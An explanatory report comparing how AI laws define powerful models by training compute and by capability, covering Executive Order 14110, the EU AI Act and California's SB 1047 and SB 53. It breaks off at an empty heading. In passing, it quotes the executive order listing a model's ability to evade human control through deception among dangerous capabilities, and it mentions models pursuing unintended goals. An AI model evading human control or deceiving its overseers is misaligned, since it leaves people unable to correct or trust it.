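# How AI laws define powerful models: compute thresholds and capability tests

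## What a legal definition of a powerful AI model must do

Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have written rules that apply only to the most powerful artificial intelligence models and the companies that build them. The duties include testing models for dangerous abilities, publishing safety plans, and reporting serious incidents to a public authority. These rules do not cover most AI models, such as a bank's fraud filter, so each law must define which models it covers. Lawmakers have based these definitions on the amount of computation used to make a model and on what the finished model can do.

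Four legal instruments show how governments have tried to define powerful AI models: a US executive order of 2023, the EU's AI Act of 2024, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and California's SB 53, which became law in 2025.

### Compute and capability

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Developers train it by exposing it to data and adjusting the parameters so that its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored with a movable decimal point. The California bills also count integer operations, so a developer could not escape them by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

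This total is different from the speed of a computer chip, which engineers state in FLOP per second, though the two are easy to confuse. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI training chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, reaching 10^26 operations would take roughly 530,000 chips running for a week, or about 10,000 running for a year. In practice it would usually take more, because chips rarely sustain their top speed.

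The number 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Each step in the exponent multiplies the number by ten, so the 10^26 threshold in the American instruments is ten times the 10^25 threshold in the European one. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about twenty months.

Training also happens in stages. The longest has usually been pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge, varied dataset. Developers then refine the model with fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). SB 53 and the AI Act both add up the compute used in these stages to get a model's cumulative compute. Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pre-training.

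A model's capability is the range of tasks it can complete and problems it can solve. This is hard to summarize for a general-purpose model, which may translate a contract, find a fault in a program and explain a chemical reaction. Its developers never drew up a full list of its uses. Researchers sample its abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. One well-known benchmark, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A high score on it is much better evidence of academic knowledge than of, say, the ability to break into a computer network.

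Compute and capability are loosely related. As compute grows, a model's error rate in its basic prediction task falls fairly smoothly, but practical abilities develop less evenly. For example, *The role of compute thresholds* reports that smaller versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that performance then appeared to jump at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

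### Measurability and fidelity

A usable definition must be measurable, meaning that developers and regulators can tell whether the law covers a given model, ideally before training starts. It must also have fidelity, meaning that the models it covers are the ones whose risks led lawmakers to act.

SB 53 explicitly includes both demands. According to the archived statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions so that "frontier model" continues to apply to models at the frontier of AI development, which is a fidelity requirement. The department must also weigh whether a developer can determine its own status before it trains or deploys a model, how complicated that determination is, and whether outsiders can check it. The department took public comments on the definitions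 until June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

If a law imposes duties before training, its definition must be usable by then. SB 1047 would have required a developer to have cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and a means of shutting the model down in place before training a model. Developers can estimate compute in advance from the number of chips they plan to use and how long they plan to run them. They can also forecast a model's capabilities, but they cannot test them before the model exists.

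Compute does worse on fidelity, because it is only a proxy for the risk that lawmakers care about. More compute tends to mean fewer prediction errors, which tend to mean greater capability, which tends to mean greater risk, but each of these steps can fail. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They consider direct estimates of risk and tests of capability better proxies, but much harder to carry out. The quantities that are easiest to measure therefore tend to be the least closely tied to risk, and most of the disagreement over these laws stems from that.

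### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A speed limit has the same problem. Suppose a town wants to stop dangerous driving. Danger is hard to measure, so the town uses speed as a proxy and sets a limit of 50 kilometres per hour. Someone who drives at 60 on a dry, empty road breaks the law but endangers almost nobody, which is over-inclusion. Under-inclusion occurs when a driver passes a school at 45 on black ice and stays within the law. Lowering the limit to 40 would catch that driver, but it would also catch many more harmless ones.

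Compute thresholds involve the same trade-off. A low threshold may cover models that pose little risk, as Heim and Koessler point out, and a high one may miss models that pose considerable risk. If compute is a poor proxy for risk, a threshold can make both errors at once, and no choice of number will remove them. In a July review of state bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that critics of SB 1047 feared its threshold would come to capture routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training. The California legislature conceded the second concern in its findings for SB 53, which acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

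How much these errors matter depends on what the law requires once a model is covered. If the developer only has to notify a regulator and run some tests, over-inclusion wastes a little money. If the law bans release, over-inclusion could keep a harmless product off the market. This is why Heim and Koessler, like *The role of compute thresholds*, argue for using compute as a first filter, then examining the model more closely to decide what precautions it needs. The closer examination can correct for over-inclusion, but a dangerous model that falls below the threshold would never be examined.

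### Rules and standards

The town could instead have told motorists to drive at a speed that is reasonable in the conditions, and left the courts to decide who had failed to. Lawyers call this kind of law a standard, and the fixed limit a rule. A rule's content is settled before people act, while a judge or official supplies much of a standard's content afterwards.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of rules and standards. Rules tend to be more expensive to create because someone must work out the right answer in advance. Standards tend to be more expensive to use because people must interpret them when deciding how to act, and adjudicators must interpret them again when judging what people did. Kaplow added that people's conduct is more likely to reflect a rule when they can cheaply find out how it applies to what they plan to do.

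Powerful AI models are a slightly odd case for this analysis, because a rule is most worth writing when it will settle thousands of cases, and here there are few. When the Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined SB 53 in October 2025, outside analysts believed that only a few models exceeded its compute threshold. A regulator could conceivably judge so few models one by one. The better argument for a rule is that companies can use it to learn their legal duties in advance, which they have good reason to want before spending $100 million or more on a training run.

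Kaplow also separated the choice between rules and standards from how detailed a law should be. A speed limit that varies with the weather, the hour and the type of vehicle is complicated, but it is still a rule. Lawmakers can likewise add a second number to a compute threshold, such as the cost of training or the developer's revenue, and still settle in advance which models the law covers.

A capability criterion (a legal test based on what a model can do) can be either a standard or a rule. "Capable of causing serious harm" is a standard, while "scores above 80 per cent on a named benchmark" would be a rule as firm as any compute threshold, although a developer would have to train the model before knowing the result. Whether such a rule can be written well depends on the quality of the tests.

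### Three ways to combine a number with a judgment

In the simplest design, the law classifies a model by whether its training compute exceeds a fixed threshold. Under SB 53, a foundation model (its term for a broadly trained, adaptable model) counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. Neither the developer nor the state can change that classification by showing that a model is more or less dangerous than its compute suggests. The legislature uses judgment when it sets the threshold and when it decides whether to change it. If the threshold misclassifies a model, the error remains until the law changes.

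A rebuttable presumption gives the number less force, because the law draws a conclusion from a simple fact unless the affected party shows otherwise. For example, many legal systems presume that a person who has been missing for seven years is dead, but the presumption no longer holds if the person is found alive. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the AI Act's legal category depends on "high impact capabilities", and a model is presumed to have them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The company behind the model may then argue that the model lacks them. The Commission can also designate a model, which means deciding individually that it belongs in the category even though its compute is below the threshold. Rebuttal is meant to correct over-inclusion and designation to correct under-inclusion, and both require somebody to assess what a particular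 model can do.

A compute threshold can also be a placeholder until a regulator replaces it. The 2023 executive order defined a "dual-use foundation model" largely by capability. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, quotes the definition, which covers models that perform well at tasks posing serious risks to security, the economy or public health, and models that someone could easily modify to do so. For its reporting duties, the order set a threshold of 10^26 operations, to apply until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions. SB 1047 had a narrower version of this arrangement. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a state agency was to choose a new compute figure from 2027, while the bill's separate test of training cost remained. If the agency missed the date, the old figure would continue until it acted.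 This kind of clause prevents a gap in the law, but it also lets a temporary number last for as long as the regulator does nothing.

### The four instruments

Only two of the four are in force. President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office, according to *House Document 119-28* (2025), a White House letter to the Speaker of the House. A new order in 2026 created a category of "covered frontier models", but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's aim as voluntary oversight, short of licensing. California's SB 1047 passed both houses at the end of August 2024, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), but the governor vetoed it.

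California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the policy group Center Forward (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that it has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that a Justice Department task force on AI litigation is targeting California's laws.

| Instrument | Date | Compute figure | Capability wording | Company-size test | Status, December 2026 |
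|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Signature: 30 October 2023 | Over 10^26 operations, as a placeholder | "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security" | None | No longer in force (revocation: 20 January 2025) |
| EU AI Act | Adoption: 13 June 2024 | Over 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | "high impact capabilities" | None | In force |
| California SB 1047 | Final passage: 29 August 2024 | Over 10^26 operations, with a new figure possible from 2027 | None in the final definition | None (training cost above $100 million instead) | Never became law (veto: September 2024) |
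| California SB 53 | Enactment: 29 September 2025 | Over 10^26 operations | None | Annual revenue above $500 million, for most duties | In force since 1 January 2026 |

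## Letting compute decide: the case for a fixed threshold and California's SB 53

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a crude first filter that separates the few most powerful models from the many others cheaply and early. They argue that six properties make it better for this purpose than any other available measure.

### Six properties of compute

Compute's most important property, and the one critics dispute most, is that it tracks capability and risk. As compute grows, prediction error falls regularly enough that researchers describe the trend with formulas called scaling laws. Heim and Koessler give two reasons why risk should rise with capability. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. People also use it more widely and depend on it more, so its failures do more harm. The second reason is less certain because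 more capable models also tend to fail less often, and Heim and Koessler say nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

Compute is also a single quantity that is easy to calculate, either from the size of the model and its training data or from records of chip use. Operation counts remain comparable over time, whereas a benchmark can go out of date within a few years. People still get the unit wrong, though. The California bill counted total operations, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for a July hearing, describes the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a speed that would take about 320 billion A100 chips.

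Developers know early how much compute a training run will use, because a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips to train and companies plan the run in detail before they pay for it. A law based on compute can therefore require precautions during training, such as security against theft of the model's parameters.

Outsiders can also check how much computing a developer used. A company that rents chips to the developer can see this without seeing the developer's data or model design. Checking a claim about capability requires access to the model and the skill to test it, and Heim and Koessler doubted in 2024 that regulators had that skill.

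A developer who evades the threshold by cutting compute, and changes nothing else, gets a weaker, less risky model. Cheating on a benchmark would be easier, because a developer could build a model that does badly on the test but keeps the ability the test was meant to detect. Better algorithms, however, let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler respond that this is ordinary progress across the whole field and should not count as evasion. That is fair to developers, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants to catch models of a given capability, because the model falls below the threshold whether or not this counts as evasion.

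Finally, training with more compute costs more, so a threshold spares small companies and universities without having to name them. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and 10^25 about $7 million. They assumed a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip and left out salaries and experiments, so the true cost of a model would be higher. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, and at that rate a $70 million training run would cost $7 million after about seven years. *The role of compute thresholds* shows how quickly the number of models above a fixed threshold can grow. Only two models had passed 10^23 operations in 2017, and more than 200 had by the time of the article.

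### Compute against the alternatives

Heim and Koessler also rated ten other measures on the same properties. The table shows their ratings for compute and five of the others. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A model trained with an efficient method counts as having used the larger amount of compute that an older method would have needed.

| Measure | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to evade | Known before training | Outsiders can check | Tracks cost |
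|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High | Medium to high |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium | Medium |
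| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium | Medium to high |

The number of parameters comes closest to compute on the practical properties, but developers can add parameters that bring little extra capability, or remove them from a finished model with little loss through a technique called pruning. The number of users helps predict how far an accident would spread, but not the risk from a model stolen before release. Effective compute would account for better algorithms, but the adjustment requires a performance measure, and researchers have not agreed on one. Heim and Koessler think effective compute suits companies' internal safety policies, but they advise regulators against using it for now.

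These ratings are Heim and Koessler's own judgments, which they call a first pass. They do not say how much weight each column deserves, and the result depends on that weighting. Four of the measures in the table track risk better than compute does, at least for some risks, and a reader who cared only about tracking risk would choose risk estimates. Compute comes out ahead because Heim and Koessler want a first filter, which has to work before training and at low cost. They accept that compute's advantage would shrink if scaling laws stopped holding, though they expect any such change to be gradual.

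### What compute should not decide

Heim and Koessler would attach only fairly light duties to a compute threshold used as a first filter. A developer above the threshold should notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results should determine the safeguards. They would allow a few precautions, such as strong security, to apply from the start, provided the developer can drop them if testing shows they are unnecessary. In general, they think cruder measures should trigger lighter duties that are easier to reverse.

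Other fields of law already use thresholds this way. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the risks it poses to society, but the user count doesn't determine what the platform must then fix. Heim and Koessler also point out that most rules about AI should ignore compute, because a hiring tool can discriminate and a model can infringe copyright at any size.

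California's advisers came to much the same view. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics to recommend a new approach. In a passage quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they concluded that "if training compute thresholds are used at all", the thresholds may work best as an inexpensive first screen. With SB 53, the legislature tried to act on their report.

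### How SB 53 defines a frontier model

SB 53 defines a frontier model in two steps, according to AGORA's copy of the statute. A foundation model is an AI model that is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". A frontier model is a foundation model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations.

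The first step excludes specialized systems. A model that only predicts the shapes of proteins would not qualify, however much compute its developer used. So although SB 53 comes closest of these laws to a pure compute threshold, it still requires a small judgment about what a model can do. That judgment would be easy for most general-purpose models trained at this scale.

The statute's total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model counts as a frontier model. If the law counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommend, it would fall below the threshold.

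They had three reasons for their recommendation. First, the scaling laws that justify compute thresholds describe pre-training. Second, when they wrote, fine-tuning typically added only about 1 per cent to the total, and at most about 14 per cent in any large model that they knew of. Third, developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, often at other companies, so somebody would have to keep recounting. The second reason can also support counting later training, since including it does no harm while the amount is small. If it grows, a law that leaves it out will miss a large part of how the model was made.

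SB 53 partly avoids the recounting problem by defining a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" the necessary compute. A start-up that uses a little compute to adapt another company's frontier model has not used 10^26 operations itself, so it appears to stay outside the law. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still wanted the bill to be clearer about models that other companies modify. Because the definition includes "intends to use", a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts the training run, well before it has a model to test.

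### The smaller models that an earlier draft covered

Until September 2025, the bill used compute to determine which companies it covered, but their duties extended to their smaller models too. In the July version, a "large developer" was anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Such a company had to publish a safety protocol for its foundation models, regardless of how much compute each one used. It could exclude models on the ground that they posed no material catastrophic risk, but the protocol had to describe how it did so. The committee's July amendments would have let a company exclude only models that were incapable of posing such a risk.

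The state set no test and left the judgment to the company, so this was not quite a capability criterion. But if a leading company built a small model with dangerous abilities, the model was in scope by default unless the company was prepared to explain in public how it had ruled out the danger.

The legislature removed this part of the bill in the amendments of 5 September. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, for a hearing six days later, lists the change as "Excluding foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold". It is one of a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns", including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and the committee gives no specific reason for it. The analysis for the full Assembly, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), repeats the item without explaining it.

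The surviving objections from industry do not explain the change either. In the letter that both analyses reproduce, the Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups complained that the bill covered too few risky models. They wanted it to focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and they cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small firms can build powerful systems. Simplicity is a plausible motive, since a large company may release many minor models and would have had to account for all of them, but this is a guess that the committee's record does not confirm.

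The July amendments would have required a company to report to the state when a model first reached one of the company's own thresholds for dangerous capability. The enacted law also omits this requirement. It requires reports of only four kinds of incident, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury.

### Where capability enters the law

Capability also matters under SB 53, but only after a model has met the compute threshold. A large frontier developer (roughly, one with revenue above $500 million) must publish a safety framework that describes the thresholds it uses to judge whether a frontier model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The framework must also describe how the developer applies safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews both before it releases the model or uses it extensively inside the company.

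The requirement to state capability thresholds came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July. Until then, the bill would have required companies to describe their testing procedures. The committee noticed that developers' most informative statements concerned thresholds. For example, Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI had written that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The committee also reasoned that outside experts could test a model against a published threshold to check whether the developer had reported honestly.

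This arrangement is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend, with one large difference. They wanted test results to determine which safeguards the law requires, but SB 53 leaves both the thresholds and the safeguards to the company. According to the committee's September analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A company could set its capability thresholds so high that no model would ever reach them, and the statute gives the state no power to lower them.

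The law puts some pressure on companies not to do this. A company must publish its framework, explain how it takes account of national and international standards, and justify any material change within 30 days. It must also follow the framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. That last duty could also discourage ambitious promises, because a company that promises less is less likely to break its commitments.

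The second stage applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a much less detailed report when it releases the model, with facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The report need not cover the model's capabilities. The company must still report serious incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

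### Weak models above the threshold, strong models below it

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. Critics make the same complaint about any law based on compute rather than capability. SB 53's second stage may address this complaint, depending on whether the threshold covers a harmless model or misses a dangerous one.

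The complaint that a compute threshold covers weak models has little force against SB 53, because covering them adds little work for the developer. Suppose a large frontier developer uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that turns out to be mediocre. The model still counts as a frontier model, so the company must assess it under its framework and publish a summary of the results. But if the model comes nowhere near the company's capability thresholds, SB 53 requires no particular safeguard. The company would probably have done much of the testing and paperwork anyway, and it can meet the publication duty with the technical report that developers commonly release alongside a model.

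Now suppose the same company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and the model is good enough at biology to help someone make a weapon. This could happen, since Anthropic has trained some of its Claude models with less than 10^26. The company would not have to cover the model in its framework or publish a report when releasing it. If something went wrong, the company would be "encouraged, but not required" to report the incident. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes only harm involving a frontier model, so it would exclude this case even if the model contributed to a thousand deaths.

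The company may test the model and publish the results voluntarily. The July draft would have required it to bring the model within its safety protocol or explain how it had excluded the model. This correction would have taken fairly little extra work, since the company already had staff, tests and a protocol for its larger models. The legislature removed that requirement, so the second stage can sort models by capability only if they are above the threshold.

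If the same biology model comes from a company that has never trained a frontier model, SB 53 imposes no duties on the developer. Even the provision encouraging incident reports covers only frontier developers. The July draft would not have covered this company either. It required the attorney general to propose a remedy to the legislature if such developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, but barred the attorney general from adding them to the law without new legislation. In the enacted version, only the legislature can change the definitions.

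Defenders of a high threshold can reasonably reply that new and unexpected abilities are most likely to appear first in the models that use the most compute, which is why Heim and Koessler consider those models the most important to cover. Smaller models tend to reach the same abilities later, as algorithms improve. *The role of compute thresholds* suggests that this delay could give people time to understand an ability, and if necessary prepare defences, before many developers can reproduce it. The argument is strongest when the larger model does reach an ability first and its developer publishes what it finds. It is weaker for specialized models, which can become dangerous in a narrow field with little compute. Even if people learn of a dangerous ability in time to prepare, SB 53 does not require the developer of the smaller model to act on that information.

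## Writing capability into the definition: the 2023 US executive order and SB 1047

A law could cover the dangerous models that SB 53 misses by naming the capability that lawmakers fear. For example, it could regulate any model that would help someone build a biological weapon, whatever the model cost to train. Compute would then be only a reason to suspect the capability until someone tests for it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the early drafts of SB 1047 both defined models partly by capability, but in both cases, who had to comply ended up depending on fixed numbers.

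### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) makes the fullest argument against relying on compute. Hooker, a computer scientist who then headed the research lab of the language-model company Cohere, argues that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do and that nobody knows how much of it makes a model dangerous.

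Her evidence for the first claim is that small models increasingly outperform large ones. Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters from her own lab, beat BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion. On a public leaderboard for openly available models, the best score among those with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Hooker attributes these gains to cleaner training data, new model designs, and methods such as distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

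These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute than they look, because they count parameters, and a small model trained on a lot of data can still use plenty of compute. Many also compare new models with old ones. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, the newsletter Transformer's reply to the critics in late 2024, concedes that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but points out that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

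Hooker's argument about what happens after training is stronger. Developers can let a model look up documents, give it tools, or have it produce many answers and keep the best one, all of which adds little or nothing to its training compute. She cites an estimate that some of these techniques bring gains of 5 to 20 times over the model's base performance. A user could also paste sensitive biological data into a model that accepts very long inputs, and the count of training operations would stay the same.

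*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) goes further, arguing that a model trained below a threshold might match models above it if it is given enough computing power when people use it. This has limits, since a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual computing power might not be able to make good use of most of it. But lawmakers would struggle to count this computing power toward a threshold, because the total would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself.

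Hooker's second claim is that no one can justify a particular number. Scaling laws predict a model's error much more reliably than they predict when it will acquire a given skill, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. There are exceptions, such as code generation, which has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. When Hooker wrote, no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over some other figure, and no model in use exceeded the American threshold of 10^26. In her view, governments had aimed at unspecified future dangers, while models far below either threshold already produced toxic text and risked leaking private data.

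### Is there anything better to measure?

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that critics offer no alternative that a regulator could measure as easily. Transformer argues that if governments replaced the thresholds with direct checks for dangerous capabilities, they would have to require expensive tests of every new model. Large companies could afford these tests, but many start-ups could not.

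Instead of a fixed compute threshold, Hooker proposes that regulators rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. The index could include compute, a measure of general performance, and specialized benchmarks for risks that worry the government, such as biological weapons. She cites the European Union's poverty line as a precedent, since it is set at 60 per cent of median income and so rises with incomes. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a short policy paper based on her essay, similarly suggests focusing on models in the upper percentiles of regularly updated benchmarks. Under either version, most start-ups would only have to run the benchmarks, while developers of the highest-ranked models would face the expensive tests.

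The index would be much harder to use than a compute threshold, though. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year and the regulator examines the top 5 per cent, or ten models. If developers also release 800 minor variants, the top 5 per cent becomes 50 models, although nothing has become more dangerous. The regulator would have to decide which variants count as separate models, which benchmarks to include and how much weight to give each. A company could not work out its rank until its competitors had reported their scores.

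A percentile also measures rank instead of danger. With 200 models each year, the regulator would examine ten whether none or thirty of them were dangerous. Hooker considers the steady number an advantage because it would give government safety institutes regular practice. That is a reasonable way to build expertise, but the number of models that need attention depends on how many are dangerous, which a percentile doesn't measure.

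The defenders' reply therefore succeeds against the index for any duty that starts before training, such as protecting a model against theft, because an untrained model has no benchmark scores. It is much weaker for duties that start at release, when a regulator could use both scores and compute. It also does not answer Hooker's main criticism, because a quantity can be easy to count and still pick out the wrong models.

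The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Hooker would keep compute as one measure among several. Heim and Koessler call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", because they see capability thresholds as a supplement to compute ones. The two sides disagree mainly over models with low compute and high scores, which Hooker's index would flag for examination and a compute filter would not.

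### The executive order's definition

The executive order put capability into the definition itself. Section 3(k), as printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), sets five conditions for a "dual-use foundation model":

- It learned from broad data.
- It "generally uses self-supervision", which means learning to predict parts of the data itself, without labels supplied by people.
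- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

The order gives three examples of such tasks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. Or it might evade human control through deception or obfuscation. The order introduces the list with "such as", so other dangers can also count.

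The first four conditions narrow the fifth considerably. A model that can only design proteins fails the breadth conditions, even if its designs are dangerous. An 8-billion-parameter model fails the size condition regardless of its performance, and Hooker's main examples were small models of this kind. NTIA, a telecommunications agency within the Commerce Department, noted that AI researchers had used the term "foundation model" without a minimum size. The order's capability definition thus contained its own size test, based on parameter count, which developers can manipulate more easily than compute.

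The capability condition is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and a loose one. To decide whether a model "substantially" helps a non-expert, someone must choose a comparison, such as a non-expert with a search engine or one with a textbook and help from a friend. The order does not specify the comparison, a level of performance, or how much work an "easy" modification can involve.

The order's definition clearly covers a model even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities. Hooker complains that a compute threshold treats models with and without safety training as equally risky, and the order's capability wording does much the same. There is good reason for this, because a thief who obtained a model's parameters could try to strip the safeguards out. The order also required companies to report how they protected those parameters.

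The order also called for the tests its definition needed, but on a slower schedule than its reporting requirement. Companies were to start reporting to the government within 90 days. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming, which is organized testing for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities. For at least the first six months of reporting, companies would have had to apply a capability definition without any official way of measuring capability.

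### The interim numbers

Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to define the "technical conditions" that would make a model or a computing cluster subject to reporting, and to update them regularly. The secretary was to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the conditions were defined, reporting would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

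A third figure applied to hardware. Owners had to report any cluster of machines in a single data centre that had fast connections (over 100 gigabits per second) and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. That is the speed of about 320,000 A100 chips running at their maximum, and it would allow a cluster to perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. The order does not explain the figure, but the government would have learned from the reports who had enough hardware to train a reportable model quickly.

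Elsewhere the order used compute even more openly as a stand-in for capability. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Commerce was to determine which models had such capabilities. Until it did, a model would count as having them, without any examination of what it could do, if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size just described.

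The order does not explain why the biology figure is a thousand times lower, but the likely reason is that biological models need far less compute than general language models, as both Hooker and Cohere observe. A protein model can be among the most advanced of its kind and still use far less than 10^26 operations. A single threshold at that level would have exempted the whole field, even though the order's first example of a dangerous task includes biological weapons.

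By the time Hooker wrote, a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of six, and many others were within a factor of ten of it. She saw no sign that these models were markedly riskier than earlier ones, and suggested that the government may have set the threshold too low.

Hooker also found a loophole in the requirement that the training data be mainly biological. A developer could raise a model's reporting threshold from 10^23 to 10^26 by keeping biological sequences just below half of the data. She names two existing models, Galactica-120B and a version of Llama adapted for proteins, that could work with biological sequences but were not trained mainly on them, so neither was likely to count as biological under the order. A threshold for one field therefore still requires a judgment about which models belong to that field.

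The order's capability definition in section 3(k) would probably have excluded a model trained only on protein sequences, because they are hardly "broad data". The biology compute figure, despite its faults, covered such a model.

### What Commerce proposed

The Commerce Department published its proposed rule on 11 September 2024. It repeats the definition of a dual-use foundation model almost word for word (Federal Register, 2024), but the duty to report does not depend on that definition. A company would have had to notify the department if it carried out "any AI model training run" with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months, whether or not the model could help with a weapon.

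After a company notified the department, the department would send it questions about its training plans, security measures and red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The government would use compute to decide which companies to question, and would learn from their answers what the models could do. This use of compute is close to the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend. Companies would have had to notify the department before a planned training run began, which was possible because they know their compute early.

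The department also made some smaller changes. It raised the connection speed in the cluster test from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre. It moved biological models to a separate survey and clarified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations.

Few companies would have had to report. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. It acknowledged that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use". It expected more companies to reach the threshold over time, but said future updates might limit the number.

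The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then the department had carried out one mandatory survey, in January 2024, of companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The proposal does not explain how the department identified them.

As a result, the order offers almost no evidence about whether a capability definition works. No agency or court publicly decided whether a particular model met section 3(k). No company had to argue about what "easily modified" means, or show that its model did not substantially help a non-expert. Commerce never replaced the interim figures with final ones, so nobody learned whether it would have kept them up to date. The order does show that officials fell back on compute when they had to apply a capability definition within months.

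The current administration has since tried a capability test without a compute figure. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency then determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Unlike section 3(k), the order specifies who decides and by what kind of test.

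Keeping the test secret makes it harder to cheat on, but also prevents developers from checking their own models. The order therefore lets developers ask the government whether a model qualifies. This works because the scheme is voluntary. A law with penalties could not easily rely on a secret threshold, because companies could not know whether they were breaking the law.

### SB 1047's similar-performance clause

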